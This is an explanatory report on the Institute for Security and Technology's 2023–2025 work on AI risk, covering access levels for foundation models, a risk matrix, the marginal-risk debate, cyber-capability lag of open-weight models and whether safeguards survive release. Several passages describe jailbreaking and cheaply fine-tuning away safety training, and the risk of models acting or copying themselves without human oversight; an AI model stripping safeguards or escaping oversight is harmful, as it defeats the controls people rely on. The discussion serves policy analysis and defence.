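# The Institute for Security and Technology's work on AI risk, 2023–2025

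## What IST is and how it came to study AI risk

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a non-profit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that studies the security problems new technologies create. It usually brings people from technology companies, governments and research institutions into closed working groups, then publishes reports that draw on their discussions. Between 2023 and 2025, its work on artificial intelligence had two main subjects. The first was how far the danger of an AI model depends on how much of the model outsiders can obtain. The second was what could go wrong when states put AI into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry the orders to respond.

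A small group of national security professionals and Californian entrepreneurs founded IST around 2016 as Technology for Global Security. It took its present name in July 2020. *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), which announced the change, described a breakdown in discussion between technologists and policymakers and said that neither could manage the coming crises alone. In 2019, the founders had asked their partners what they most needed. They wanted trusted places to meet, experts from outside the usual circle, and someone to carry ideas through to implementation. The closed working group answers the first two requests fairly directly.

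Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive and a co-founder, came to AI from defence. According to IST's profile, Reiner's career included a civil service post in the Pentagon's policy office, several years at the arms manufacturer Raytheon, and a term as senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff. South Asia has two nuclear-armed rivals, and nuclear risk has remained a major subject of Reiner's writing, including all three of IST's main reports on AI and nuclear command, which Reiner co-wrote.

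In the years that matter here IST sorted its work into three areas. Future of Digital Security dealt with the risks of society's dependence on digital systems, Geopolitics of Technology with the effect of new technologies on the balance of power, and Innovation and Catastrophic Risk with technological threats to the existence of society. AI cut across all of them. (By late 2026 IST had reorganised and made AI a portfolio of its own.)

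IST's nuclear and military work on AI is older than its work on access to AI models. *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, a timeline of its projects, starts with a roundtable of AI developers in 2017. It then lists a 2018 project on AI and warfare, joint with a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and a January 2019 meeting on modernising nuclear command systems. IST took up access to AI models only in 2023, when a public dispute over it was already under way.

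### Models, weights and forms of access

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta introduced in February 2023, had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

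Developers can give outsiders access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. If users can download the model, the developer loses all of these controls. Users can run their copies unobserved and train them further on new examples, which is known as fine-tuning. Those examples may teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copies if it later regrets the release.

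An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model has to meet more conditions. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose. Its definition of open-source AI, issued in October 2024, also requires developers to release the training code and a detailed description of the training data. Many models that companies advertise as open source don't meet this definition, because their licences are too restrictive or the companies don't describe the training data.

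*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer 2023), IST's first report on the subject, used "foundation model" in a narrower sense than usual. Its definition, taken from work by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It is doubtful that many of the models people could download in 2023 met this definition. The report is therefore best read more as a warning about where open release was heading than as a measurement of the harm those models were already doing.

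In the nuclear reports, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, support leaders' decisions and transmit nuclear orders. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains that NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use (positive control) and never go off otherwise (negative control). A state that worries most about losing its leadership in a first strike may lean towards positive control and accept a greater danger of launching by mistake. Any new component, including AI, can shift the balance between positive and negative control.

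### The dispute of 2023

Until 2023, a few well-funded companies built most of the strongest language models and mainly offered them through products and APIs. Some groups released open models instead. EleutherAI, a research collective, began doing so soon after it was founded in July 2020. In the summer of 2022, BigScience, a coalition of volunteer researchers, released BLOOM, a large multilingual model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, supported the project.

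Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face who had earlier worked on the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, tried to get the discussion away from a choice between two extremes. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which appeared in February 2023, Solaiman distinguished six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI published in successively larger versions;
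- hosted access, where people use the system through the developer's own interface;
- access through a cloud service or API;
- downloadable access;
- fully open release, as with BLOOM.

Solaiman argued that a developer has to weigh the drawbacks of each level of openness for each system, rather than recommending one level for every model. Closed systems concentrate power in a few companies and keep outside researchers from examining them, while each step towards openness gives the developer less control over what users do. Solaiman also argued that safeguards are necessary at every level.

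Within weeks the debate had its central example, Meta's LLaMA. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced the model under a licence for non-commercial research, and said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone put the weights online, and by 3 March people were sharing them as a torrent, a file that users copy directly from one another. The leak showed that even if a developer vets every applicant carefully, a single recipient can permanently undo its limits on access. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of misuse before the release.

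Meta continued to favour open release. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, held that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In July the company released Llama 2, this time for commercial use as well, and called it open source. Brammer objected to the label. Llama 2 was an open-weight model but not an open-source one, because its licence barred the largest companies from using it without separate terms from Meta and barred everyone from using it to improve a competing language model. Brammer put the threshold for large companies at 700 million daily users and mentioned a fee, but the licence counts monthly users and requires companies above the threshold to request a licence from Meta, which may refuse.

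Those who favoured open release had a serious case, based partly on the history of software. In 2000 a committee of advisers to the US president had concluded that open-source development could produce high-quality programs and might have security advantages over proprietary development, since more people can look for flaws. On 31 October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation published a joint statement, signed by LeCun and others, which applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that open and proprietary models both carry risks and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The analogy is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. The maintainers of open-source software can issue a repair that most users want to install, but a person who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to accept a safer version.

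The US government had taken up the question one day earlier. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful foundation models with widely available weights and to report to the president within 270 days on their risks, benefits and possible policies. The order did not restrict the release of weights, which it recognized could benefit innovation but also allow safeguards to be removed. The consultation created official demand for the kind of analysis IST was then preparing. In a statement dated 1 November, IST commended the order and offered to help identify gaps. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

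IST's own report came out on 13 December 2023, after six months of staff research, interviews, a survey and closed meetings. Like Solaiman, its author thought "open versus closed" too crude, and proposed a gradient of access with seven levels. Compared with Solaiman's scale, IST's omits staged release, adds a level for developers who publish only a paper, and splits API access and downloads into two levels each. The two download levels separate models that require the developer's approval from those that don't, and LLaMA moved from the first to the second when it leaked. The scales differ more in purpose, since Solaiman's was a guide to trade-offs, while IST used its own to argue that most kinds of risk grow as access widens.

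### From access to risk reduction

The main AI publications of the period were these:

- 27 February 2023: *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, by Wehsener and colleagues, on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems and measures to build confidence between states.
- 13 December 2023: *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, by Brammer, on six kinds of risk at seven levels of access.
- 17 June 2024: *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, by Louie Kangeter, on measures against malicious use at each stage of a model's life.
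- October 2024: *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.
- 10 December 2024: *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, by Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Tiffany Saade, on eleven past failures in other industries.
- March 2025: *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, by the same authors, on ways to avoid such failures in AI.
- July 2025: *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, by Alice Saltini, Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner, a primer on warning, decision support and targeting.
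- September 2025: *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, by Mishra and Reiner, a primer on the kinds of AI in these systems.

The project behind the reports on foundation models began as the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative. Kangeter still used that name in June 2024. By 17 December, when IST's *Q&A* (2024) introduced the first compliance report, the working group had become the AI Risk Reduction group. An archive page for the *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* uses the new name but still describes the "risks and opportunities of increased access". The initiative's later project page drops the phrase "increased access" and refers to the risks and opportunities of foundation models.

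Within about eighteen months, IST's inquiry into the openness of AI models widened into one about AI risk in general, and the change of name followed. Brammer's six categories of risk had become a work programme. Kangeter covered malicious use, and Tkeshelashvili and Saade covered compliance failure. In March 2025 IST announced renewed support from the McGovern Foundation (2025) and said the next phase would cover "taking humans out of the loop", with particular attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These risks also arise with closed models. A bank that uses a closed model through an API can break the law with it, and an agent can act without human approval whoever holds its weights.

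In 2025, IST returned to the protection of model weights, setting up the SL5 Task Force to work out how AI companies could secure their models against the most capable state attackers.

### Who paid for the work

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that promotes the use of AI for social purposes, supported the access project from its first report and renewed its support in 2025. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the work on AI in cybersecurity. The US State Department's arms control bureau was the first funder of the nuclear work, sponsoring the report of February 2023. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on nuclear weapons policy, has funded that work since November 2024, according to IST's announcement of the new nuclear initiative (2024).

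The sources differ on which grant supported the access report. Google's *Strengthening Cybersecurity in an AI-Powered Future* lists it among the research that Google.org supported, but the report acknowledges only the McGovern Foundation. Google may have included it as related work by a grantee.

IST says in its *Intellectual Independence Policy* that it keeps control of sponsored work and accepts money only from donors who do not seek to influence its research. Google also describes the researchers' views as independent and does not endorse any particular proposal. Outsiders can only partly check these assurances. IST publishes the names of its donors, but some remain anonymous, and the list in its *2025 Annual Report* does not show how much each donor gave. The report shows revenue of $9.7 million for the year, about 96% of it from non-government grants and none from the US government.

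The published record gives little sign that a company bought IST's conclusions on access. Meta had the most to lose from an argument against open weights, yet IST's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) and *Annual Report 2023* (2024) both list it as a donor. IST made that argument in 2023 and also criticised Meta's use of the term "open source". Meta was still a donor in 2025. Google had a commercial reason to welcome the argument because it sold access to closed models, but it also published the weights of some of its own models, from BERT in 2018 to Gemma in February 2024.

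Funding is more likely to influence which questions a think tank asks. Several of IST's supporters give money because they expect advanced technology to cause catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, a donor in 2025, had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre contributed to the access report. That report studied the risks of openness on the grounds that people already understood the benefits well. Advocates of open models would dispute that starting point, but it does not imply that any donor asked for it.

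Anonymity in the working groups raises a similar difficulty. The access report names fifteen contributors, including Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, so the group was not limited to one side of the debate over them. But other members were unwilling to be named, and Brammer acknowledges that the report sometimes relies on the group's collective judgment where research and data were lacking. Readers cannot check who made a given judgment or whether that person's employer had a stake in the answer.

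## IST's case that risk rises with access, and the case against it

Brammer's December 2023 report centers on a matrix that rates each kind of risk at each level of access. The matrix took shape over many rounds of debate and drew on a survey sent to AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities. Brammer does not say how many people answered the survey, and the fifteen named contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in the report, so the ratings are best read as the opinion of an informed group.

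### Seven levels and six risks

The levels of access run from 0 to 6:

- Level 0, fully closed: nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the model. DeepMind's Gopher was an example.
- Level 1, paper publication: the developer describes the model in a technical paper.
- Level 2, query API: outsiders send requests to the developer's servers and see only the output.
- Level 3, modular API: the model stays on the developer's servers, but users can also examine some components or learn how the developer trained it.
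- Level 4, gated download: people can download the model once they have registered or applied. Meta's OPT-175B worked this way.
- Level 5, non-gated download: anyone can download the model, without tracking, payment or terms of use, though the developer may hold back some components.
- Level 6, fully open: anyone can download every component. The examples are BLOOM and Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

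Malicious use, the most familiar of the six risks, includes fraud, disinformation, repression by authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure. In a race to the bottom, developers cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors. Capability overhang is IST's term for abilities that a model's developers did not foresee. Compliance failure is the breakdown of the technical, legal or policy rules on how people build and use a model. "Taking the human out of the loop" means a model acts without a person's approval, or copies or improves itself without oversight. IST had already raised this concern in its nuclear report that February. Reinforcing bias means a model with skewed training data or a flawed design deepens existing prejudice and inequality.

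Brammer also classified each risk by its source. Upstream risks come from the model and its developer, and downstream risks come from what users do with the model. Malicious use is downstream, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop are both upstream and downstream, and the other three risks are upstream.

The ratings in the report's text are as follows:

| Risk | 0: Fully closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
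|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium or medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
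| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

One cell has two ratings because Brammer rates compliance failure inconsistently, first as medium for levels 4 and 5 together, then as medium-high for level 5. Brammer probably intended the second rating, since it comes with an explanation that the developer has even less control without gating.

The risk of malicious use rises because each level of access reduces the skill and money a wrongdoer needs. Someone who has only a paper would have to rebuild the model. A user of a query API can try to get around the model's safeguards (jailbreaking), but the developer can limit the number of requests or cut the user off. Someone who has downloaded the model can simply retrain it. The developer cannot recall the copy and, without gating, may not know who has it.

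For capability overhang, Brammer considered how likely an unexpected ability is to appear, whether it could lead to harm, and whether the developer would deal with it in time. The working group believed that outsiders make most such discoveries. The developer can monitor outsiders who use an API and withdraw the model if necessary, but it may never learn what they discover using their own copies. The risk rating therefore rises from low at level 3 to medium-high at level 4.

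Access to a model's internals may help people find its biases, but wide use of the model spreads them. A query API gets the worst rating because a service like ChatGPT reaches millions of people who see only its answers. Fully open models allow the closest scrutiny, but a developer that corrects the bias cannot make people replace their old copies. Brammer thought this largely cancelled the benefit of scrutiny and rated fully open models medium.

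### A current model on the scale

DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how the matrix works in practice. In its documentation, DeepSeek (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, released on 24 April 2026. Anyone can download the weights and code under the MIT License, which permits almost any use. DeepSeek describes the training data only in general terms, as public material from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. (A newer version, which appeared on 13 August, has the same licence, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).)

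V4-Pro is clearly above level 4, but whether it belongs at level 5 or 6 depends on which components count. Brammer's list of the most commonly released components consists of the architecture, the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the algorithms, but not training data. That explains how Mistral 7B could count as fully open even though Mistral withheld its training data, and it would put V4-Pro at or near level 6. However, in the passage on downloads, Brammer names training datasets among the components a developer may withhold. On that reading, both V4-Pro and Mistral 7B belong at level 5.

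In the level 5 column for V4-Pro, the risk of a race to the bottom is high, bias is medium, and the other four risks are medium-high, if one takes the second rating for compliance failure. At level 6, those four become high. It is hard to see why publishing the training data should make such a difference. A criminal needs the weights and a way to run them, while the data mainly help researchers study bias or check the developer's claims.

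Brammer's own evidence also suggests that the line is in the wrong place. To support the high rating for malicious use at level 6, the report cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But Meta released Llama 2 with licence terms and without its training data, which puts it at level 4 or 5, so if the experiment justifies a high rating, it does so at those levels.

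V4-Pro also fits several levels of access. DeepSeek sells access to it through an API and has published a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This makes little difference to the risk of malicious use, which presumably depends on the most open channel. Brammer rates the risk of bias as low for a paper, high for a query API and medium for a download, but gives no rule for combining these ratings.

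Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Solaiman, whose gradient IST built on, argued with Bommasani and other colleagues in *Beyond Release* (2025) that access also depends on hardware, cost, technical skill and ease of use. They estimated that running an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, on one's own machines took at least $256,000 worth of graphics chips. But a good interface can let malicious users with few technical skills use a model, whether or not its weights are open. A scale based on release alone doesn't account for either effect.

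### How well the ratings support the conclusion

Brammer concluded that four of the six risks increase with access, that the risk of a race to the bottom also increases if one assumes the winner takes the whole market, and that bias fluctuates. The table supports this only loosely. Its ratings for capability overhang and the race to the bottom both drop from level 1 to level 2. The low rating for a race at level 2 is especially odd because the report describes an "all-out race" already under way among leading companies, most of which offered their models through products and APIs. Brammer justifies the rating by arguing that competitors learn little about a model from its outputs, but a popular product can put pressure on them even if they don't know how it works.

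Almost half of the increase in risk comes between levels 3 and 4, where the model leaves the developer's servers. If each change of rating counts as one step, which is crude, the five risks other than bias rise by twenty steps in total between levels 0 and 6, and nine of those steps come at that point. The ratings suggest that "open versus closed" captures much of what matters, though Brammer thought the distinction too simple.

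The ratings also don't account for a model's capability. Brammer's definition limits the inquiry to highly capable models, but a downloadable model from 2023 and V4-Pro fall in the same column. Some contributors were aware of the problem. In *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), the statement that accompanied the launch, Jeffrey Ladish said that nobody knew what models would be capable of a year later or how dangerous they would be. A matrix that rated capability as well as access would have stayed useful for longer.

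Two rows, with 14 of the 42 ratings, rest heavily on the group's judgement. Brammer had little research on capability overhang. There was no known study of the human being taken out of the loop, and the report presents the ratings as the group's best estimate. Brammer also treated risk as greater wherever there were unknowns, which is a defensible precaution but means that a high rating may partly reflect ignorance.

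The matrix leaves out benefits by design. Brammer discusses them separately and gives two reasons not to treat them as decisive. First, most benefits are downstream, so many people must put in time and money to realise them, whereas a single bad actor can cause harm with few new resources. Second, developers can provide some of the same benefits, including competition, through APIs and other controlled access. The second reason is weaker for work that requires the weights, such as research into a model's inner workings, and for hospitals and banks that cannot send their data to another company.

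### The argument from marginal risk

Two months after IST's report, 25 researchers from universities, non-profits and companies published what became the standard objection to reasoning of this kind, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They accepted that developers permanently lose control of an open model, but argued that this does not show how much harm a release will cause. Estimating that harm requires knowing the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. For example, an open model that explains how a dangerous pathogen works adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

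Brammer's matrix compares each level of access with the others but has no baseline outside the scale, so a reader cannot tell whether "high" means a great deal of new harm or a slightly easier way to do something people already do.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a type of misuse: identify the threat and who would carry it out, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was by Seger and colleagues, apparently the source of Brammer's definition of a foundation model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study may still be right, but such a study doesn't by itself show that open models increase the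 danger.

The method can produce findings for or against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop or phone, and bypass any safeguards.

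Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Capability overhang is a danger of this second kind. Brammer rated it on thin evidence, while Kapoor and colleagues left it out, and neither approach is satisfactory.

The US government largely adopted the marginal approach. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments for an inquiry prompted by Biden's executive order. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already available.

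NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It reported, for example, that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than material on the internet did. It advised the government to be ready to act and to monitor the risks, particularly by tracking the "policymaking runway", the time it takes for an ability in leading closed models to appear in open ones. Restrictions work best before an ability reaches an open model, because the ability may then be impossible to remove from circulation.

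Under the third condition, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add a little risk and together add a lot, without any one of them seeming risky enough to stop. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also recognised that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released.

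Industry argued more forcefully for openness in 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In response, technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The letter had 32 signatories at first, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and the version on Microsoft's site in August had more than 200.

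The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued mainly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to simulate attacks and find flaws first. They added that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can steal them, they can fail in ways outsiders never see, and relying on a few of them leaves a society with single points of failure. Open weights also let a hospital or a start-up adapt a model, keep its data to itself and avoid dependence on one supplier. IST's matrix leaves out these substantial benefits.

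Many of the letter's signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies rent out the machines. But OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, also signed, although Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that they were not among the first. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied ever having advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He also disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following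 critique from Palantir's Karp*, and the letter contains no data on that point.

### What release adds

Both sides accept that releasing an open model is permanent, but they disagree about how much risk it adds. That depends partly on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, provides the best measurement of that delay for cyberattacks. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

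AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models on cyber tasks. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

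Supporters of open weights can point out that, on these figures, an open release rarely gives attackers an ability that closed models did not already have. Defenders who use the best closed models get several months to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same tools. If attackers can get past the safeguards of closed models, an open release adds even less to what they can do.

Those who share IST's view conclude from the same figures that any dangerous ability in a closed model will probably become permanently available to everyone within about half a year, without the developer's controls. It may also be cheap to use. At list prices, a full run of the network test cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The head start also helps only organisations that use it to repair their systems, and many are slow to do so.

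The lag alone is not enough to choose between these readings, because it measures when an ability spreads, not how much damage follows. But it does weaken the reassuring 2024 judgement about software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. Its tests could not show whether open models would match those advances as quickly.

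The shorter lag also creates a problem for NTIA's advice to watch and wait. The executive order gave the agency about nine months to produce its report, which is longer than the lag AISI measured in 2026. A government that starts studying a dangerous ability only when it appears in a closed model will probably still be studying it when an open model with the same ability comes out.

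## IST's proposals for reducing the risk, and whether they work on open-weight models

Kangeter concluded in IST's June 2024 report on malicious use that a developer's best chance to make an open model safer comes before release, because the developer cannot take back the weights afterward. Malicious use was the first of Brammer's six risks to have its own study.

Kangeter divides the life of a model into seven stages. A developer collects and cleans the training data, designs the model's architecture, trains and evaluates the model, and deploys it. Companies then build applications on the model, people use them, and someone monitors and maintains it all. Five principles guide the choice of measures: balancing innovation against caution, sharing responsibility among everyone involved, keeping models accurate, demanding only what is technically feasible, and revising the rules as the technology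 changes.

The report's most useful idea is that a harm can be prevented at a different stage from the one where it occurs. Malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can reduce it upstream, for example by changing what the model learns. Kangeter thought this mattered most for open models, because nobody can centrally enforce limits on what people do with their own copies. The report therefore recommends that their developers concentrate on responsible data collection, red teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses) before release, and transparency about how they built the model.

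The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, later took a similar position. It acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

### The measures applied to a fraud

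Kangeter lists 24 measures against malicious use, but five repeat earlier ones, leaving 19. To see which depend on control of the weights, suppose a gang wants a model to write thousands of personalised emails that trick people into making payments. The gang can use a model through an API or download one.

| Kangeter's measures | Model behind an API | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about data sources, data checks, privacy techniques | Work | Work if the developer applies them before release |
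| Expert round tables, research grants, whistleblower protection, security audits of training | Work | Work about as well |
| Red teaming | Can lead to fixes before and after release | Can change only what the developer has not yet released |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | A fix reaches every user | A fix reaches only users who choose the new version |
| Human oversight of applications | The developer can make it a condition of service | Depends on the law and on whoever builds the application |
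| Prosecution | The developer's logs can provide evidence | Works, but usually without such logs |
| Reporting channels, with publicity, confidentiality and regular review | The developer can close the gang's account | Police, banks or email providers must act instead |
| Security standards against theft of the weights | Work | Have no purpose after release |
| Continuous monitoring, anomaly detection | Work | The developer cannot see private copies, and users can remove detectors |
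| Restrictions on use | The developer can refuse service | A licence can forbid fraud but not stop it |

By this count, seven of the measures work about as well on the downloadable model, eight work less well, and four largely stop working. But most of the seven do little to stop the gang, since measures such as research grants and whistleblower laws affect fraudsters indirectly at best. The four that largely stop working include the ones that would have interrupted the fraud in progress.

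Restrictions on use still have some effect on people who operate openly. Kangeter points out that an app store can remove an application built on an open model. Large companies also have reason to respect a licence. But licences have a poor record of stopping determined users. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

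Red teaming also has to change to be of much use to developers of open models. Testers who only send prompts learn how the model behaves as released, but the gang can retrain it before using it. OpenAI accounted for this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Kangeter describes red teaming in terms of simulating malicious use and adversarial testing, which could include a test of this kind but doesn't require one.

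### Can safeguards survive release?

Kangeter's advice depends on whether safeguards that a developer builds in before release will last once other people hold the weights, which the report does not settle. The evidence IST had cited in 2023 suggested that they would not, since researchers had cheaply removed a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues agree, and add that users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model and that standard tests often miss the change.

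Safety training is easy to undo because it mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little further training can bring it out. If the developer leaves that knowledge out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which is harder.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that could help someone learn about biological threats. They used a list of terms to pick out suspicious documents, then a classifier to examine them more closely. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, while earlier safeguards, which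 developers add after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities.

This is the best evidence for Kangeter's upstream strategy, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or by a search tool. They were also much smaller than a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a large model may be able to infer more from the data that remains. Most importantly, filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. A model that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that can repair software has most of what it needs to find flaws in it. Any filter that stopped the gang in the example would also make the model useless to everyone else.

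Filtering also conflicts somewhat with IST's own principles. Kangeter's commitment to accuracy includes a warning against censorship and against altering facts to make a model more agreeable, and a biological filter removes accurate information. The conflict is probably manageable, since a model that knows nothing about a pathogen need not say anything false about it, and Kangeter elsewhere wants training data free of "malicious content". But the data check on Kangeter's list is meant to find anomalous or suspicious entries that could corrupt a model, so it would not necessarily catch an accurate virology textbook.

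Özcan and colleagues describe three options for developers besides filtering: training a model so that its safeguards resist removal, encrypting its parameters so that only users with a key can modify it, and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training. They call all three early-stage and technically demanding, and it remains uncertain whether an attacker can restore unlearned knowledge by retraining the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and that people can use such models without being monitored.

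For now, developers can make some dangerous knowledge hard to restore, but they cannot prevent a willing user from retraining a capable open model to stop refusing requests. Kangeter was right about where to focus effort, but the report was less clear about how little most upstream measures would do against fraud, propaganda and hacking, the misuses it discusses at greatest length.

### Strengthening the targets

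If the model can't be relied on to refuse, the people it could harm need better defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's October 2024 study of AI in cybersecurity, by Jennifer Tang, Tiffany Saade and Steve Kelly, is mostly about such defences. They reviewed recent literature, then surveyed and interviewed established companies, start-ups, consultancies and threat researchers. They asked how each organisation used AI for security, whether attackers' use of AI was changing the threats it saw, and what it expected from attackers and defenders.

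IST's main finding was that AI gave defenders the advantage in the near term. A company knows its own network and its users' habits, a software maker has its own source code, and both can buy help from security firms, which were adopting AI quickly. Attackers had gained speed and scale rather than new abilities, and probably only the most sophisticated states were keeping pace, except in personalised phishing, where AI already helped criminals of every kind.

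The study makes seven recommendations:

- protect sensitive data from AI-assisted analysis, for instance with encryption and strict limits on access;
- use other ways of detecting deepfakes alongside watermarks;
- replace weak logins with methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys;
- teach the public about AI-driven deception;
- combine human and AI work to improve software;
- bring AI into security operations, while protecting the AI models themselves;
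- expose as few systems as possible to the internet.

Nearly all of these measures work equally well against open and closed models. A physical security key that won't log in to a fake website protects its owner no matter which model wrote the phishing email. But they take time and money, and the authors warned that the longer-term outlook might be "dismal for poorly defended enterprises".

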